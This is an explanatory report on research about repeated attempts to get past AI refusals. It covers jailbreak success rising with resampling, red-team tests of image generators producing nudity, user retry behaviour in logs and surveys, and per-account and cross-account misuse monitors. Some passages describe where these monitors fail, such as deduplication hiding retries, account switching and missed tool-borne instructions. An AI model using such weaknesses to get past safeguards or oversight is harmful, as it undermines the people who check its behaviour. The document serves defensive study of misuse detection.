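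The pattern does seem to carry over. When Feng and colleagues tested the commercial model GPT-4.1-mini, success also kept rising with repetition, though this test again lacked a product's safeguards. If a model uses random sampling, its refusal under greedy decoding is weak evidence that it will refuse on the thousandth attempt.

### Whether a success can happen again

A user who succeeds after many attempts may not succeed again soon, because one late success does little to offset the failures before it. In the Beta mixture with α = 0.4 and β = 4, a request that succeeds at the first attempt has a 26% chance of succeeding at the next one. If the first success comes at the tenth attempt, the chance is about 10%, and if it comes at the hundredth, about 1.3%.

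Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, describe a request that worked in only five of ten consecutive attempts, although the published attack method that produced it had a reported success rate of 80%. This anecdote led them to test four automated attack methods on five open models with between one billion and 70 billion parameters. They used two versions of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as judges. They counted an attack as successful only if the judge returned a harmful verdict every time it was asked, and they varied the number of verdicts required.

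Monteuuis and colleagues found that requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered the measured success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they tested. One method's rate fell from 96% to 80%. The methods' ranking did not change, so the researchers conclude that published rankings are fairly reliable but published rates are too high.

Their experiment shows less about repeatable outputs than it first appears to. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so that the same reply always received the same verdict, and they attribute it entirely to randomness in the judge. The inconsistency they measured was therefore in the grading, and a user who obtained a harmful reply once might still obtain it again just as easily.

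Requiring ten harmful verdicts out of ten is also a strict rule. A judge that recognises a harmful reply 95% of the time would flag it ten times in a row only 60% of the time, so the rule would discard many genuine successes. One method's success rate under this rule was 32% at a judge temperature of 1.0 and 86% at a temperature of 0. In their introduction, Monteuuis and colleagues describe this 54-point gap as randomness inflating the single-verdict rate, but their results show the ten-verdict rate falling as randomness grows.

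The sample may also be very small. The paper mentions a set of ten requests with five runs each, but the margins of error in its appendix are based on 1,000 requests. If ten is right, a measured rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 67% to 89%.

Attack methods usually stop at the first success. Monteuuis and colleagues also ran them with a stricter filter that accepted a request only after ten harmful verdicts in a row. Requests that passed this filter scored 12 to 30 points higher in the later ten-verdict test than requests accepted after a single verdict. Many first successes are therefore due to chance, though the results don't separate chance in the model's reply from chance in the judge's verdict.

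They also tested whether commercial models repeat themselves by sending 20 harmless prompts, ten times each, to two Anthropic models at a temperature of 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched its earlier text exactly in 98.5% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 58.5%. Someone trying to reproduce a reported output may therefore fail even with the same model, request and settings.

Published success rates therefore depend on what a researcher counts. In the same Beta mixture, 41% of requests succeed at least once in ten attempts, 9% of single attempts succeed, and only about 0.02% of requests succeed all ten times. A paper could report any of these as "the success rate". The right choice depends on the harm. A person who wants one sexual image of a classmate needs only one success, because the image can be copied. Someone running an ongoing, automated message fraud needs a request that works reliably.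 Counting only repeatable successes would make sense for the fraud, but it would hide most of the risk from the image.

### A test of image generators

The most recent image test comes from White Circle, an AI security company. It published a preprint, *RISE* (2026), in September and later ran the same automated test on newer models from OpenAI and Google. White Circle counted an attempt as a success if at least one of its three images broke the rules on nudity. The first column of figures below gives the success rates that the news site EURweb reported. The last column converts each rate into the chance that a single image breaks the rules, assuming the three images are independent.

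| Model | At least one of three images | Implied rate per image |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Nano Banana 2.1 (Google) | 20.7% | 7.4% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-Image-2.5-Flare (OpenAI) | 7.8% | 2.7% |
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI, older) | 13.3% | 4.6% |

The converted rate per image is close to the lowest possible value. If the three images from one request tend to pass or fail together, the rate could be much higher, up to 20.7% for Nano Banana 2.1. Either way, both newer models did worse than their direct predecessors by a factor of more than two.

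As EURweb points out, these rates do not show how likely an ordinary user is to see an explicit image. White Circle's system deliberately varied its request to get past the safeguards, and the three images add only a little plain repetition. The test ran through a public programming interface, according to Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026), and consumer app users may face different checks. The 13% in that headline matches DALL·E 3, which is not the model behind today's ChatGPT images. The study did not document any actual victims.

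Judge error matters here too, although it accumulates far less over three images than over 10,000 replies. White Circle calibrated its criteria against human reviewers, but the preprint still describes the judging of images as noisy. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless images, that alone would produce a rate of about 3%, which is nearly all of GPT-Image-2's 3.3% but little of Nano Banana 2.1's 20.7%. The increase for Google's model is therefore better supported. The increase for OpenAI's model depends more on the judge making the same mistakes on both models being compared, so that the errors cancel out.

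White Circle offers two possible explanations for why the newer models did worse, though Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* describes them as unproven. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or developers may have put more effort into capabilities than into safeguards. OpenAI states in its system card that Images 2.5 builds on the safety system of Images 2.0, with added safeguards for the risks of a more capable model. If so, these may not have kept up with the model, at least for the kind of request White Circle used. OpenAI's own figure of 1.09% is not directly comparable with White Circle's results, because it covers many kinds of prohibited content and comes from the larger Images 2.5 model.

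OpenAI wrote that card before the follow-up test became public, so it is not a reply to it. Watson reports that OpenAI and Google did not at first answer questions from the technology site Ars Technica about the results. Infobae adds that White Circle had shared its findings with some AI companies through personal contacts.

White Circle has an interest in the subject because it works in AI security and its founder, Denis Shilov, wants governments to require independent safety tests. It said it would present the full study at the NeurIPS conference in November and release the code, which would let the companies repeat the test on their own models. One of its engineers, Dmitrii Kharlapenko, complained that the field has no agreed minimum standard for measuring this kind of weakness. Even a simple standard would have to specify the number of images per request, the number that must break the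 rule, and the judge's error rate on harmless pictures.

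## Usage logs and surveys: how often ordinary users try again

Before a company treats repeated requests as a warning sign, it needs to know how often people make them in everyday use. The experiments so far measured only what repeated requests can extract from a model. The evidence on everyday use comes from logs of what people typed into image generators and chat assistants, and from a survey that asked people what they had done.

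### Sessions with image generators

Xie, Pan and colleagues (2023) provided the early baseline in *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems*. They studied four weeks of prompts sent in the summer of 2022 to Midjourney, a commercial image generator used through the chat platform Discord. They also studied DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts to the open image generator Stable Diffusion. They counted a user's prompts as one session until the user paused for more than 30 minutes, a rule borrowed from web search research. The web search figures below come from earlier research.

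| | Midjourney | DiffusionDB | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,665 | 10,380 | – |
| Sessions | 14,232 | 161,001 | – |
| Mean requests per session | 10.2 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Median requests per session | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Median number of terms changed between one request and the next | 3 | 5 | – |

The means are far above the medians because some sessions are very long. Half of the DiffusionDB sessions had at most five prompts, so the other half must have averaged at least 22 to bring the overall mean to 13.7. For Midjourney, the longer half must have averaged at least 16. A company that capped sessions at the median length would interrupt up to half of them, including those of its most committed users.

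Researchers usually sort web searches into three types, by whether the person wants to reach a known site, find information or complete a task such as booking a flight. Xie and colleagues argue that image generation adds another type, the exploratory prompt. The user has only a vague idea of the picture and deliberately allows for several results, either by relying on the model's randomness or by swapping words to see what changes. When users changed only one term between prompts, common swaps included "man" and "woman", "red" and "blue", and "cat" and "dog". Xie and colleagues judged 33 of the 60 most common swaps to be exploratory. Others were refinements, such as a corrected spelling.

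Users can also explore by sending the same text again. Eight of the 20 most frequent prompts in DiffusionDB each came from a single user, and one of those users sent the same prompt 1,010 times. Xie and colleagues suggest that these users were taking advantage of the model's randomness. They can't confirm this, and a script may have sent some of the requests.

Exact repetition is common beyond these extreme cases. DiffusionDB contains about 2.21 million prompts but only 1.82 million distinct ones, so about 390,000 prompts repeated an earlier text. Some repeats came from different people typing the same words, such as "cat", but only 16,950 distinct prompts had more than one user, and only 782 had five or more. Based on the published figures, different users could account for at most about 77,000 repeats. The rest, at least 14% of all prompts, came from users resending their own text. These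 figures cover every kind of prompt, so some of the repetition may have been probing.

### Successive tries at one picture

A session can cover several unrelated pictures, so Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023), in *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, tried to isolate the attempts at a single picture. They collected prompts from a Midjourney channel for newcomers between January and March 2023. They joined two consecutive prompts into one thread if one contained the other, or if the words they shared made up more than 30% of all the words in the pair. This rule scored 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1 when compared with 500 prompts that one of the three had sorted by hand.

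Most people moved on quickly. The 107,051 threads averaged 1.58 prompts, and only 645 of them (0.6%) reached ten. The longest had 77. On a service with a million threads a day, 0.6% would still be about 6,000 threads daily. Midjourney returned four pictures for each prompt, so a thread of ten prompts produced 40.

These figures probably understate how long people persist. The researchers removed about three-quarters of the prompts, including those in other languages and those that contained a reference image. A run of tries that mixed text-only prompts with image prompts would therefore look shorter than it was. They also removed prompts without a matching picture, and attributed the missing pictures to technical problems. Prompts blocked by a filter would have no picture either, so the data are of little use for measuring retries after a refusal.

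Within the threads of ten or more, prompts consistently became longer, repeated more words, used more stock phrases such as "highly detailed" and became easier for a language model to predict. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found signs that users were both adding details they had left out and adapting to wording the model handled well. This makes probing harder to detect, because people who are probing also adjust each request based on the previous output.

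Ordinary users asked Midjourney to enlarge a picture after only 25% of prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat such a request as a rough sign of satisfaction, and by that measure most prompts did not give users what they wanted.

Both image studies describe products from 2022 and early 2023. Current generators may need fewer tries to produce a usable picture, but companies advertise editing over many rounds, so sessions could now be shorter or longer. The prompts came from Discord channels where other members could see them, which may have discouraged people from asking for prohibited content.

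### Re-attempts in chat conversations

For text assistants, much of the evidence comes from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with OpenAI's models. Its creators gave users free access to the models in return for permission to share the logs. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to label user messages in the conversations that had more than one user message.

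Of these messages, 27.1% opened a conversation and 40.4% made a new request. In 26.5%, the user tried again and refined the request or gave feedback. Another 4.8% repeated the request without adding anything useful, and about 1% expressed praise. Excluding opening messages, about 43% of user messages were re-attempts, with or without feedback. After the fifth turn, re-attempts with feedback made up 83% of user messages.

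The labels can both overcount and undercount re-attempts. One example of a re-attempt is a user who asks what a hood means in a fictional world and then asks how different social classes there see it, which many people would call a follow-up question. But a substantially reworded request counted as new. Of these figures, the 4.8% comes closest to measuring use of a retry button, but pressing the button sends no new message, so a count of messages would miss it.

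Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand. They defined negative feedback broadly, including rephrasing a request, pointing out an error and asking for missing information. At the second turn, 30 of 34 WildChat conversations contained feedback, nearly all of it negative, compared with 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations that contained feedback. LMSYS comes from a website where visitors compare models, so its users are often testing the models and make more odd or badly defined requests.

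A stricter definition gives a much lower rate of dissatisfaction for the same source. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to apply nine criteria for dissatisfaction, such as a complaint about a factual error or a request for a revision, and found it in only 13,582 of 148,715 WildChat conversations, or 9%. Even with written criteria, the model and human labellers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A company measuring how often its users are dissatisfied could therefore get a figure near 10% or far above it, depending on its definition.

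Few of these re-attempts followed a refusal. Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 replies from each of six groups. For both LMSYS and WildChat, they took replies that drew negative feedback, replies that drew positive feedback and replies picked at random. Refusals made up about 2.5% of the LMSYS groups and under 1% of the WildChat groups, with similar rates for positive and negative feedback. The comparison between positive and negative feedback is weak, because the automatic labels behind it found only 36% of the feedback that the researchers had identified by hand. The low overall rate is more reliable, since it also holds for the random replies.

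Requests that led to positive feedback scored slightly higher for toxic language than random ones. Liu and colleagues read these requests and found that users tended to praise a model for answering an inappropriate request instead of refusing, so positive feedback doesn't show that a request was harmless.

### What people do when a conversation goes wrong

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a more recent and much larger study, examined 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from April and May 2026. Anthropic's software labelled the conversations, and the Stanford University researchers received only figures for groups of similar conversations. They found friction, which they defined as anything that slowed the user's progress, including vague requests, wrong answers and misunderstandings, in 49.7% of conversations.

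The table shows how users responded. It leaves out some smaller categories, so the shares don't add up to the total.

| Response | Share of conversations with friction | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the misunderstanding or supplied what was missing | 49.7% | 24.7% |
| Restated the request | 22.3% | 11.1% |
| Restarted within the same conversation | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Passive responses, including giving up | 21.3% | 10.6% |

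The figure for restarts is too low, as Shao and colleagues acknowledge, because it misses anyone who opened a new chat instead. They don't report a separate figure for people who gave up. The passive group combines people who dropped the subject with people who simply told the assistant to fix the problem, so at most 21.3% visibly gave up.

Correcting the assistant worked better than restating a request. Corrections led to a productive outcome in 62% of cases. When users only reworded their request, 20% of cases ended unproductively, or 40% if an image had been removed first. People who only reword probably have more reason to try again, and their conversations would contain the near-duplicate requests that a detector looks for.

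Adversarial intent was the labeled cause of only 0.6% of the friction, which is about 750 conversations, or 0.3% of the total. The 0.3% is a minimum, because Anthropic had already removed the conversations that broke its usage policies, at most just under 5% of the sample, and probing would be concentrated among those. One group of users in the remaining data pressured the assistant to get past a refusal. The researchers classed this as an active way of recovering from friction, alongside correcting an error.

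The labels had little independent testing. For each label, Shao and colleagues compared the labelling model's answers with their own on ten WildChat conversations. Agreement began at 56%, and they adjusted the instructions until it reached 100% on those same conversations. They could not check the labels against the Claude conversations, so the shares are best read as approximate.

They also found that long conversations often involve serious work. Conversations about private tasks with no lasting consequences averaged 6.5 turns, while those about tasks with major legal, financial or public consequences averaged 12.4. A limit on the number of turns would therefore most affect people such as a small business owner drafting a contract.

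### People who admit trying to get round a refusal

Logs don't record motives, so researchers also survey users. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed British adults through the online panel Prolific in June and July 2024. They screened a nearly representative sample of 3,270 people, of whom 35.7% used a chatbot such as ChatGPT at least weekly. After removing people who failed a quality check or answered too quickly, they had 906 regular users.

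Of the 834 who answered the question about refusals, 351 (42%) had met at least one. When asked whether they had ever tried to make the chatbot produce something it had intentionally refused at first, 107 of 338 people said no, 114 said once and 117 said several times. The 231 who had tried were 68% of those who answered this follow-up question. The paper also gives them as 28% of the 834 and 25% of the full sample. Applying these last two percentages to the screening sample suggests that 9% to 10% of British adults had tried to get round a refusal by the middle of 2024.

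These numbers are consistent with the low refusal rates in the chat logs, because a large share of regular users can encounter refusals even when refusals are rare. If a chatbot refuses 1% of the time and refusals are independent, a user has a 42% chance of seeing at least one in about 54 replies.

Grosse and Ebert offered three motives, and people could choose more than one. Of the 231 who had tried, 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's capabilities and boundaries, 121 did it for entertainment and 120 wanted specific information. They report that 191 people named only one motive, but that doesn't fit their other totals, which add up if 126 people named one, 65 named two and 38 named all three. The mistake understates how often motives overlap, since nearly half of these people had more than one. Even a company that could see a user's motives would often find curiosity together with a real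 wish for the answer.

Some of the 231 were probably probing, but others had been refused by mistake. One was writing a book that needed a gory scene, and another knew that the chatbot had misread a harmless request. The survey had no question about the content of the refused requests, so the size of each group is unknown. It is also unclear how hard people tried, because "several times" could mean three attempts or hundreds.

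The survey was anonymous to encourage honesty, but some respondents may still have hidden what they did, and others may have forgotten a refusal that didn't matter to them. The results also come from one country and the chatbots of 2024.

The survey gives little support for profiling users who try to get round refusals. When Grosse and Ebert put gender, self-rated chatbot knowledge, age, education and other factors into one statistical model, none of them reliably predicted who had tried. Without the other factors taken into account, about 32% of the men had tried, compared with 16% of the women, and people who rated their own chatbot knowledge highly were more likely to have tried.

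### Features that are weak evidence of probing

The number of requests in a session is weak evidence of probing unless it is very high. In DiffusionDB, a rule that flagged sessions with more than five requests would catch up to half of all sessions. A rule against sending the same text twice would catch at least about one prompt in seven. A rule that waited for ten closely related requests in a row would flag much less ordinary use, because only 0.6% of Midjourney threads got that far. Those threads could still belong to as many as 2% of users over about five weeks.

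Changes to a request also do little to distinguish probing from ordinary use. Ordinary users swap single words when they are exploring and adjust their wording to suit the model when they persist. Complaints and corrections are normal in long chats, and so is a curt tone. Shao and colleagues classed users as blunt in 81.5% of conversations.

Most people who meet a refusal have tried again at least once, so trying again is weaker evidence of probing than it may seem. If every prober has done it, along with 68% of ordinary users who have met a refusal, then knowing that a user has done it raises the odds that they are a prober by only about half. That could justify a closer look, but not a strike.

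A long run of refusals on the same subject should be more informative, because refusals make up less than 3% of replies in the chat logs and most users would rarely get several in a row. People with a legitimate reason to ask, such as crime writers and nurses, might get such runs, but neither the logs nor the survey measured how often this happens.

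## Detecting deliberate probing: tests on benchmarks and simulated traffic

A company can't have people read every session, so it needs software to pick out the few that look like probing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, propose two signals. The first is a user submitting several near-duplicates of requests the product has already refused. The second is a rapid change in a session's purpose, for example from ordinary questions to requests for sensitive data. Their position paper includes no tests, so it gives no error rates for either signal.

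Suppose two people each send an image generator 12 versions of a request in a normal half-hour session. One wants a poster of a dragon and changes the colour, the pose and the lighting, and the product draws every version. The other keeps trying to get a picture that the product won't draw, and 10 of the 12 versions are refused. The changes from one version to the next may be equally large in both sessions. The second session differs because most of its requests are refused and the refused element stays the same while the wording around it changes.

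Repeated refusals can still be a misleading signal, because people with a legitimate reason to ask, such as nurses, may also be refused several times in a row. A count of refused near-duplicates measures how persistent someone is, but not whether the refusals were right, so the detector also has to judge the content of the requests.

A change of purpose is weak evidence on its own because ordinary sessions often cover several unrelated subjects. It matters only when the new purpose is risky. Looking for such changes can also miss slow escalation, including Zhang and colleagues' example of a user who is refused several times and then moves gradually towards a phishing email. To catch this, they propose scoring the safety of every turn and raising an alert when the scores keep falling. Plain repetition may produce neither pattern because the user wants the same thing throughout, so near-duplicates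 are a more useful signal for regeneration.

### A monitor that follows one account

A stateful monitor is a detector that uses earlier requests as well as the current one. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a monitor that follows one account. They built it to catch people who split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts, not people who repeat one request. It works in four steps:

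1. A small classifier scores each request for harmfulness. The researchers used Llama Guard 3 after training it further on a fifth of their test material.
2. The monitor stores up to 30 requests per account, keeping those with the highest scores from the account's whole history.
3. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the stored requests, from most to least harmful, and decides whether the user as a whole looks harmful.
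4. If the answer is yes, the system refuses everything the user asks from then on.

A simpler monitor would read only a user's most recent requests. Brown and colleagues found that this worked when about half of the requests were harmful but failed when harmful requests were rarer, because newer ordinary requests displaced the earlier harmful ones.

A rough calculation shows how much the stored list helps. The further-trained classifier had an AUC of 0.76 on split-up tasks, meaning it scored a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one 76% of the time. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose an account has made 400 requests, 40 of them harmful. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the 30 highest-scoring requests would include about 11 harmful ones, compared with about three in the latest 30.

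The table shows how much the account's history improved detection on split-up tasks.

| Model that makes the decision | AUC on single requests | AUC on the account's stored requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, further trained | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model gained more, which Brown and colleagues attribute to its greater ability to reason over a long input. The stored history also improved detection of an automated method that keeps revising one request, which is the closest their tests come to probing by repetition. Such methods produce openly suspicious requests, which were also easier to recognise individually. The further-trained classifier had an AUC of 0.89 on these requests, compared with 0.76 on split-up tasks.

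Even with the history, precision (the share of flagged users who are harmful) fell as harmless requests made up a larger share of harmful users' records. Every classifier in the test also produced many more false alarms in this harder setting.

The stored list could also be unfair to long-term users. After 30 requests, an ordinary user's list contains everything they have asked, but after 400 it contains only the 30 requests that look worst. Under the same bell-curve assumption, those 30 would score higher on average than a typical harmful request, so the language model has to identify them as innocent from their content. A company could reduce the problem by deleting old entries or by giving the model the total number of requests the list was drawn from.

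The harmless test users asked questions adapted from a benchmark on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Leading models almost never refuse these questions, but the users asking them are harder to tell from harmful users than typical customers asking for recipes. The results therefore can't predict the false positive rate for an ordinary product.

### A monitor that compares accounts

The one-account monitor depends on a user keeping the same account, because a new account starts with an empty list. Some of the same researchers addressed this in a later study, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), which describes a monitor that groups similar requests from any account. They also designed it for split-up tasks, in this case cyberattacks that use AI agents (models that can act through software tools).

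A language model first scores each new request, together with the conversation so far, for suspiciousness. Another model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system then adds the request to the cluster of earlier requests whose centre is closest, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough. It keeps the most suspicious requests in each cluster.

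Most requests are not reviewed. A reviewing model reads the evidence only if the new request has a high score or if several moderately suspicious entries have accumulated from different sessions. It then allows or refuses the request. Five requests with middling scores might each pass alone but together trigger a review.

Comparing a request with the cluster centres takes much less work than comparing it with every earlier conversation. For about 99% of requests, the delay stayed close to that of an ordinary monitor that judges one conversation at a time. The reviewing model added noticeable delay mainly in the slowest 1%.

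The researchers mixed 50 attack tasks into harmless conversations from coding and web agents and compared the two kinds of monitor. They counted a task as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attack tasks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
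| 100 | One conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

In the runs with 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the cross-account monitor also detected harmful tasks sooner. The study's main measure of delay, the number of harmful steps before detection, fell from 37.2 to 25.4. A missed task counts at its full length, so this figure reflects both how many tasks the monitor caught and how early it caught them.

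Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. Their table doesn't show this clearly, because they used different thresholds at the two traffic levels, but it does show detection getting harder. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, catching about 85% of tasks meant refusing something in roughly 3% of harmless conversations. With 100, that share rose to 4.30%. One of their streams contained 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, so even at the lower rate of 1.47%, about 400 harmless conversations included a refusal. A real product would probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

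Six testers who knew how the monitor worked spent two months trying to defeat it, making more than 100,000 attempts across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user IDs. The finding most relevant to regeneration was that the monitor also caught repeated attempts to get round a refusal. Brown and colleagues had not designed it to do this and were surprised that it did. The testers reused variants of the same request even when they changed accounts, and the variants accumulated as evidence.

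The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the rate rose early and then levelled off. This suggests that a company looking for persistent probers would gain more from linking sessions than from reading one conversation for longer. But the test consisted of attacks, so it doesn't show how many ordinary users would be flagged for repeating themselves.

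It also showed that the system sometimes spread related requests over neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous entries stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. In response, the researchers checked several related clusters at once, removed duplicates and gave the reviewing model only the most suspicious entries.

Removing duplicates makes regeneration harder to detect. If someone presses a retry button 50 times, the cluster would presumably keep one copy of the request, and the monitor would miss the other 49. A company could solve this by storing a count with each entry.

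### Judging one request by several outputs

A company can also use sampling defensively by generating several outputs for a request and treating the request as unsafe if any of them is harmful, rather than judging it by its wording or a single output. Luo and Gowda tested this with one to five outputs per request on four small open models. More outputs revealed more harmful behaviour, but most of the gain came by about the third. They recommend three as a balance between coverage and cost.

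With three outputs per request, they counted only 16 harmful results for one model and four for another. They used simple rules rather than human reviewers to identify harmful outputs.

Checking three outputs per request catches most of the requests that checking five would catch, but not most of those that could give a persistent user a harmful output. In the Beta mixture from the earlier calculations, which averages a 9.1% chance per attempt, at least one harmful output appears for 21% of requests within three outputs, 29% within five and 89% within 1,000. Checking three outputs works best on requests that succeed easily. It would catch a request with a 50% chance per attempt about 88% of the time, but one with a 1% chance only 3% of the time. A cap on attempts does little against the easy requests, so the two measures complement each other.

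Generating three outputs also costs about three times as much as generating one, and it gives the output filter three chances to raise a false alarm. A company could limit both problems by using the method only on requests that another signal has already marked as suspicious.

### How current monitors compare

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) is a broader comparison that tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 synthetic conversations in which an AI agent works for a user. In some, the user splits up a harmful task. In others, a malicious instruction reaches the agent through one of its tools, for example in an email it reads.

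The table covers the split-up tasks, with Google's open model Gemma 4 26B as the monitor. The last column gives the share of harmful conversations first flagged between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. Each column uses the threshold that gave its best result while flagging at most 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor judges | Harmful conversations caught | First flag at the right time |
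|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, without the history | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, with the whole conversation as background | 94% | 43% |
| Passages that another model extracts from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

History again improves detection, but the flags are poorly timed. Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early flags and found that one conversation contained nothing harmful up to that point. An early flag may justify closer attention, but it is a poor reason to punish anyone.

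Pramod and colleagues also created versions of the harmful conversations in which the agent refuses. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, the monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations with most of the models tested. The researchers count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. But for a company looking for probing, a refused request is part of the evidence, so a flag would be useful if it added the refusal to the account's history. Interrupting the user would punish them for a request that the product had already handled.

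A monitor can also detect one kind of attack well and miss another. The one that judged the whole conversation had an AUC of 0.96 on split-up tasks but only 0.52, close to guessing, when the malicious instruction came through a tool. The benchmark doesn't cover repeated attempts at a single refused request. The cross-account exercise suggests that some monitors will also work on those, but a company should test this on its own product first.

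The benchmark has other limits. One Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated tool results, and language models marked where the harm began. Two such models chose exactly the same point in 67.5% of the 40 conversations they both marked. Pramod and colleagues caution that good results on their benchmark don't show how well a monitor would work against someone trying to evade it.

### When probing is rare

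These tests contain a much larger share of misuse than an ordinary product would. Suppose 20 of a product's 10,000 long sessions are probing, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 18 probing sessions and about 100 ordinary ones, so about 15% of the flagged sessions would be probing (the detector's precision). The 0.2% share of probing sessions is an assumption, but it is close to the minimum of 0.3% for adversarial conversations in the Claude logs.

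The next table applies other error rates to the same 10,000 sessions. The rates in the last two rows come from the studies above and illustrate the scale of the problem, although those studies counted attack tasks or conversations rather than sessions.

| Detector | Probing sessions flagged | Ordinary sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
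| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| Cross-account monitor (65.8% and 1.47%) | 13 | 147 | 8% |
| Monitor of the agent's actions, with history (94% and 10%) | 19 | 998 | 2% |

Catching every prober barely improves precision, but cutting the false positive rate by 90% raises precision to 64%. The October benchmark's 10% limit on false positives would therefore be far too loose for everyday traffic, unless a much more accurate second check followed.

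Precision also improves when probing is more common among the sessions checked. If 200 of the 10,000 sessions were probing instead of 20, the original detector would reach 65% precision. A company could easily raise the share of probing sessions by running the detector only on sessions with several near-duplicate requests that were refused.

AUC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common harmful cases are. Luo and Gowda report an AUC of 0.67 for a simple word-based detector on a Gemma model's replies, about 2% of which were harmful. They also report that the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision as the detector catches more of the harmful cases, was only 0.051, compared with about 0.02 for guessing. Most of the detector's alarms would still have been false.

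If the company in the main example suspended every flagged user automatically, it would suspend more than five ordinary users for each prober. Human reviewers spending ten minutes on each of the 118 flagged sessions would need about 20 hours. If they confirmed 90% of the real cases and mistakenly confirmed 5% of the others, about 16 probing sessions and five ordinary ones would remain, for a precision of 76%. Zhang and colleagues recommend ranking alerts by severity so that reviewers see the most serious ones first.

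Requiring flags in two separate sessions may be a simpler solution, but it would probably flag more than one ordinary user in 10,000. That would be the rate if false alarms were independent, but, as with strikes, they probably fall mostly on the same few people, such as crime writers. Repeated flags are therefore a reason to review an account, and automatic measures are best limited to those that do little harm when they are wrong, such as refusing one request or slowing down the next few attempts.

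### Intent, changing patterns and stored histories

Some requests contain no clue to why a person is asking. A request for a picture of a named woman at the beach could come from her husband making a birthday card or from someone harassing her. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* that malicious requests resembling ordinary ones generally passed a filter more often than obviously abnormal ones. People they surveyed also disagreed about whether models should answer ambiguous everyday requests.

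A person's history helps establish their intent only if their other requests show what they want. A company doesn't always need to know the intent, because an output filter can block a sexual image of a real person whatever the reason for the request. Intent matters more when the company decides whether to penalise the account, which is another reason to keep that decision separate from blocking an output.

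Detectors also become outdated. Zhang and colleagues argue that companies need to keep expanding their collections of suspicious patterns, and warn that ordinary use changes too, for instance after a product launch. If a new picture style became popular, thousands of accounts might send near-duplicate requests within days, and a cross-account monitor could group them with a few suspicious ones. The company would then need to adjust its threshold for review, preferably using a fresh sample of ordinary traffic.

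A new version of the model can have the same effect. Luo and Gowda trained their word-based detector on the outputs of one Qwen model. Its AUC was 0.95 on a larger Qwen model but 0.52 on a Gemma model. A company that replaces its model should therefore retest any detector that relies on outputs.

A monitor that tracks each account separately can't follow a user who switches accounts, unless the company can link the accounts in some other way. Comparing requests across accounts reduces this problem, but the resulting clusters of similar requests may come from unrelated people. The company can use a cluster to refuse a request, but similarity to a stranger's requests is weak grounds for suspending someone, so a suspension would need evidence from that person's own account.

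Both kinds of monitor also require the company to keep people's requests. The one-account monitor stores the 30 requests that look most harmful. For an ordinary user, these may include the most private ones, about health, sex or a violent relationship. The cross-account monitor shows one person's conversations to a model that is judging someone else. In their ethics statement, Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". None of these studies measured the harm to privacy or asked users what they would accept.

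Stored histories can also leak. Zhang and colleagues warn that logs and monitoring systems may expose sensitive data to staff or outsiders who should not see it. They recommend masking such data before storage, tracking how often the masking works, and recording who opens the logs. They also note that attackers can sometimes reconstruct text from embeddings, so storing only embeddings wouldn't remove the risk.

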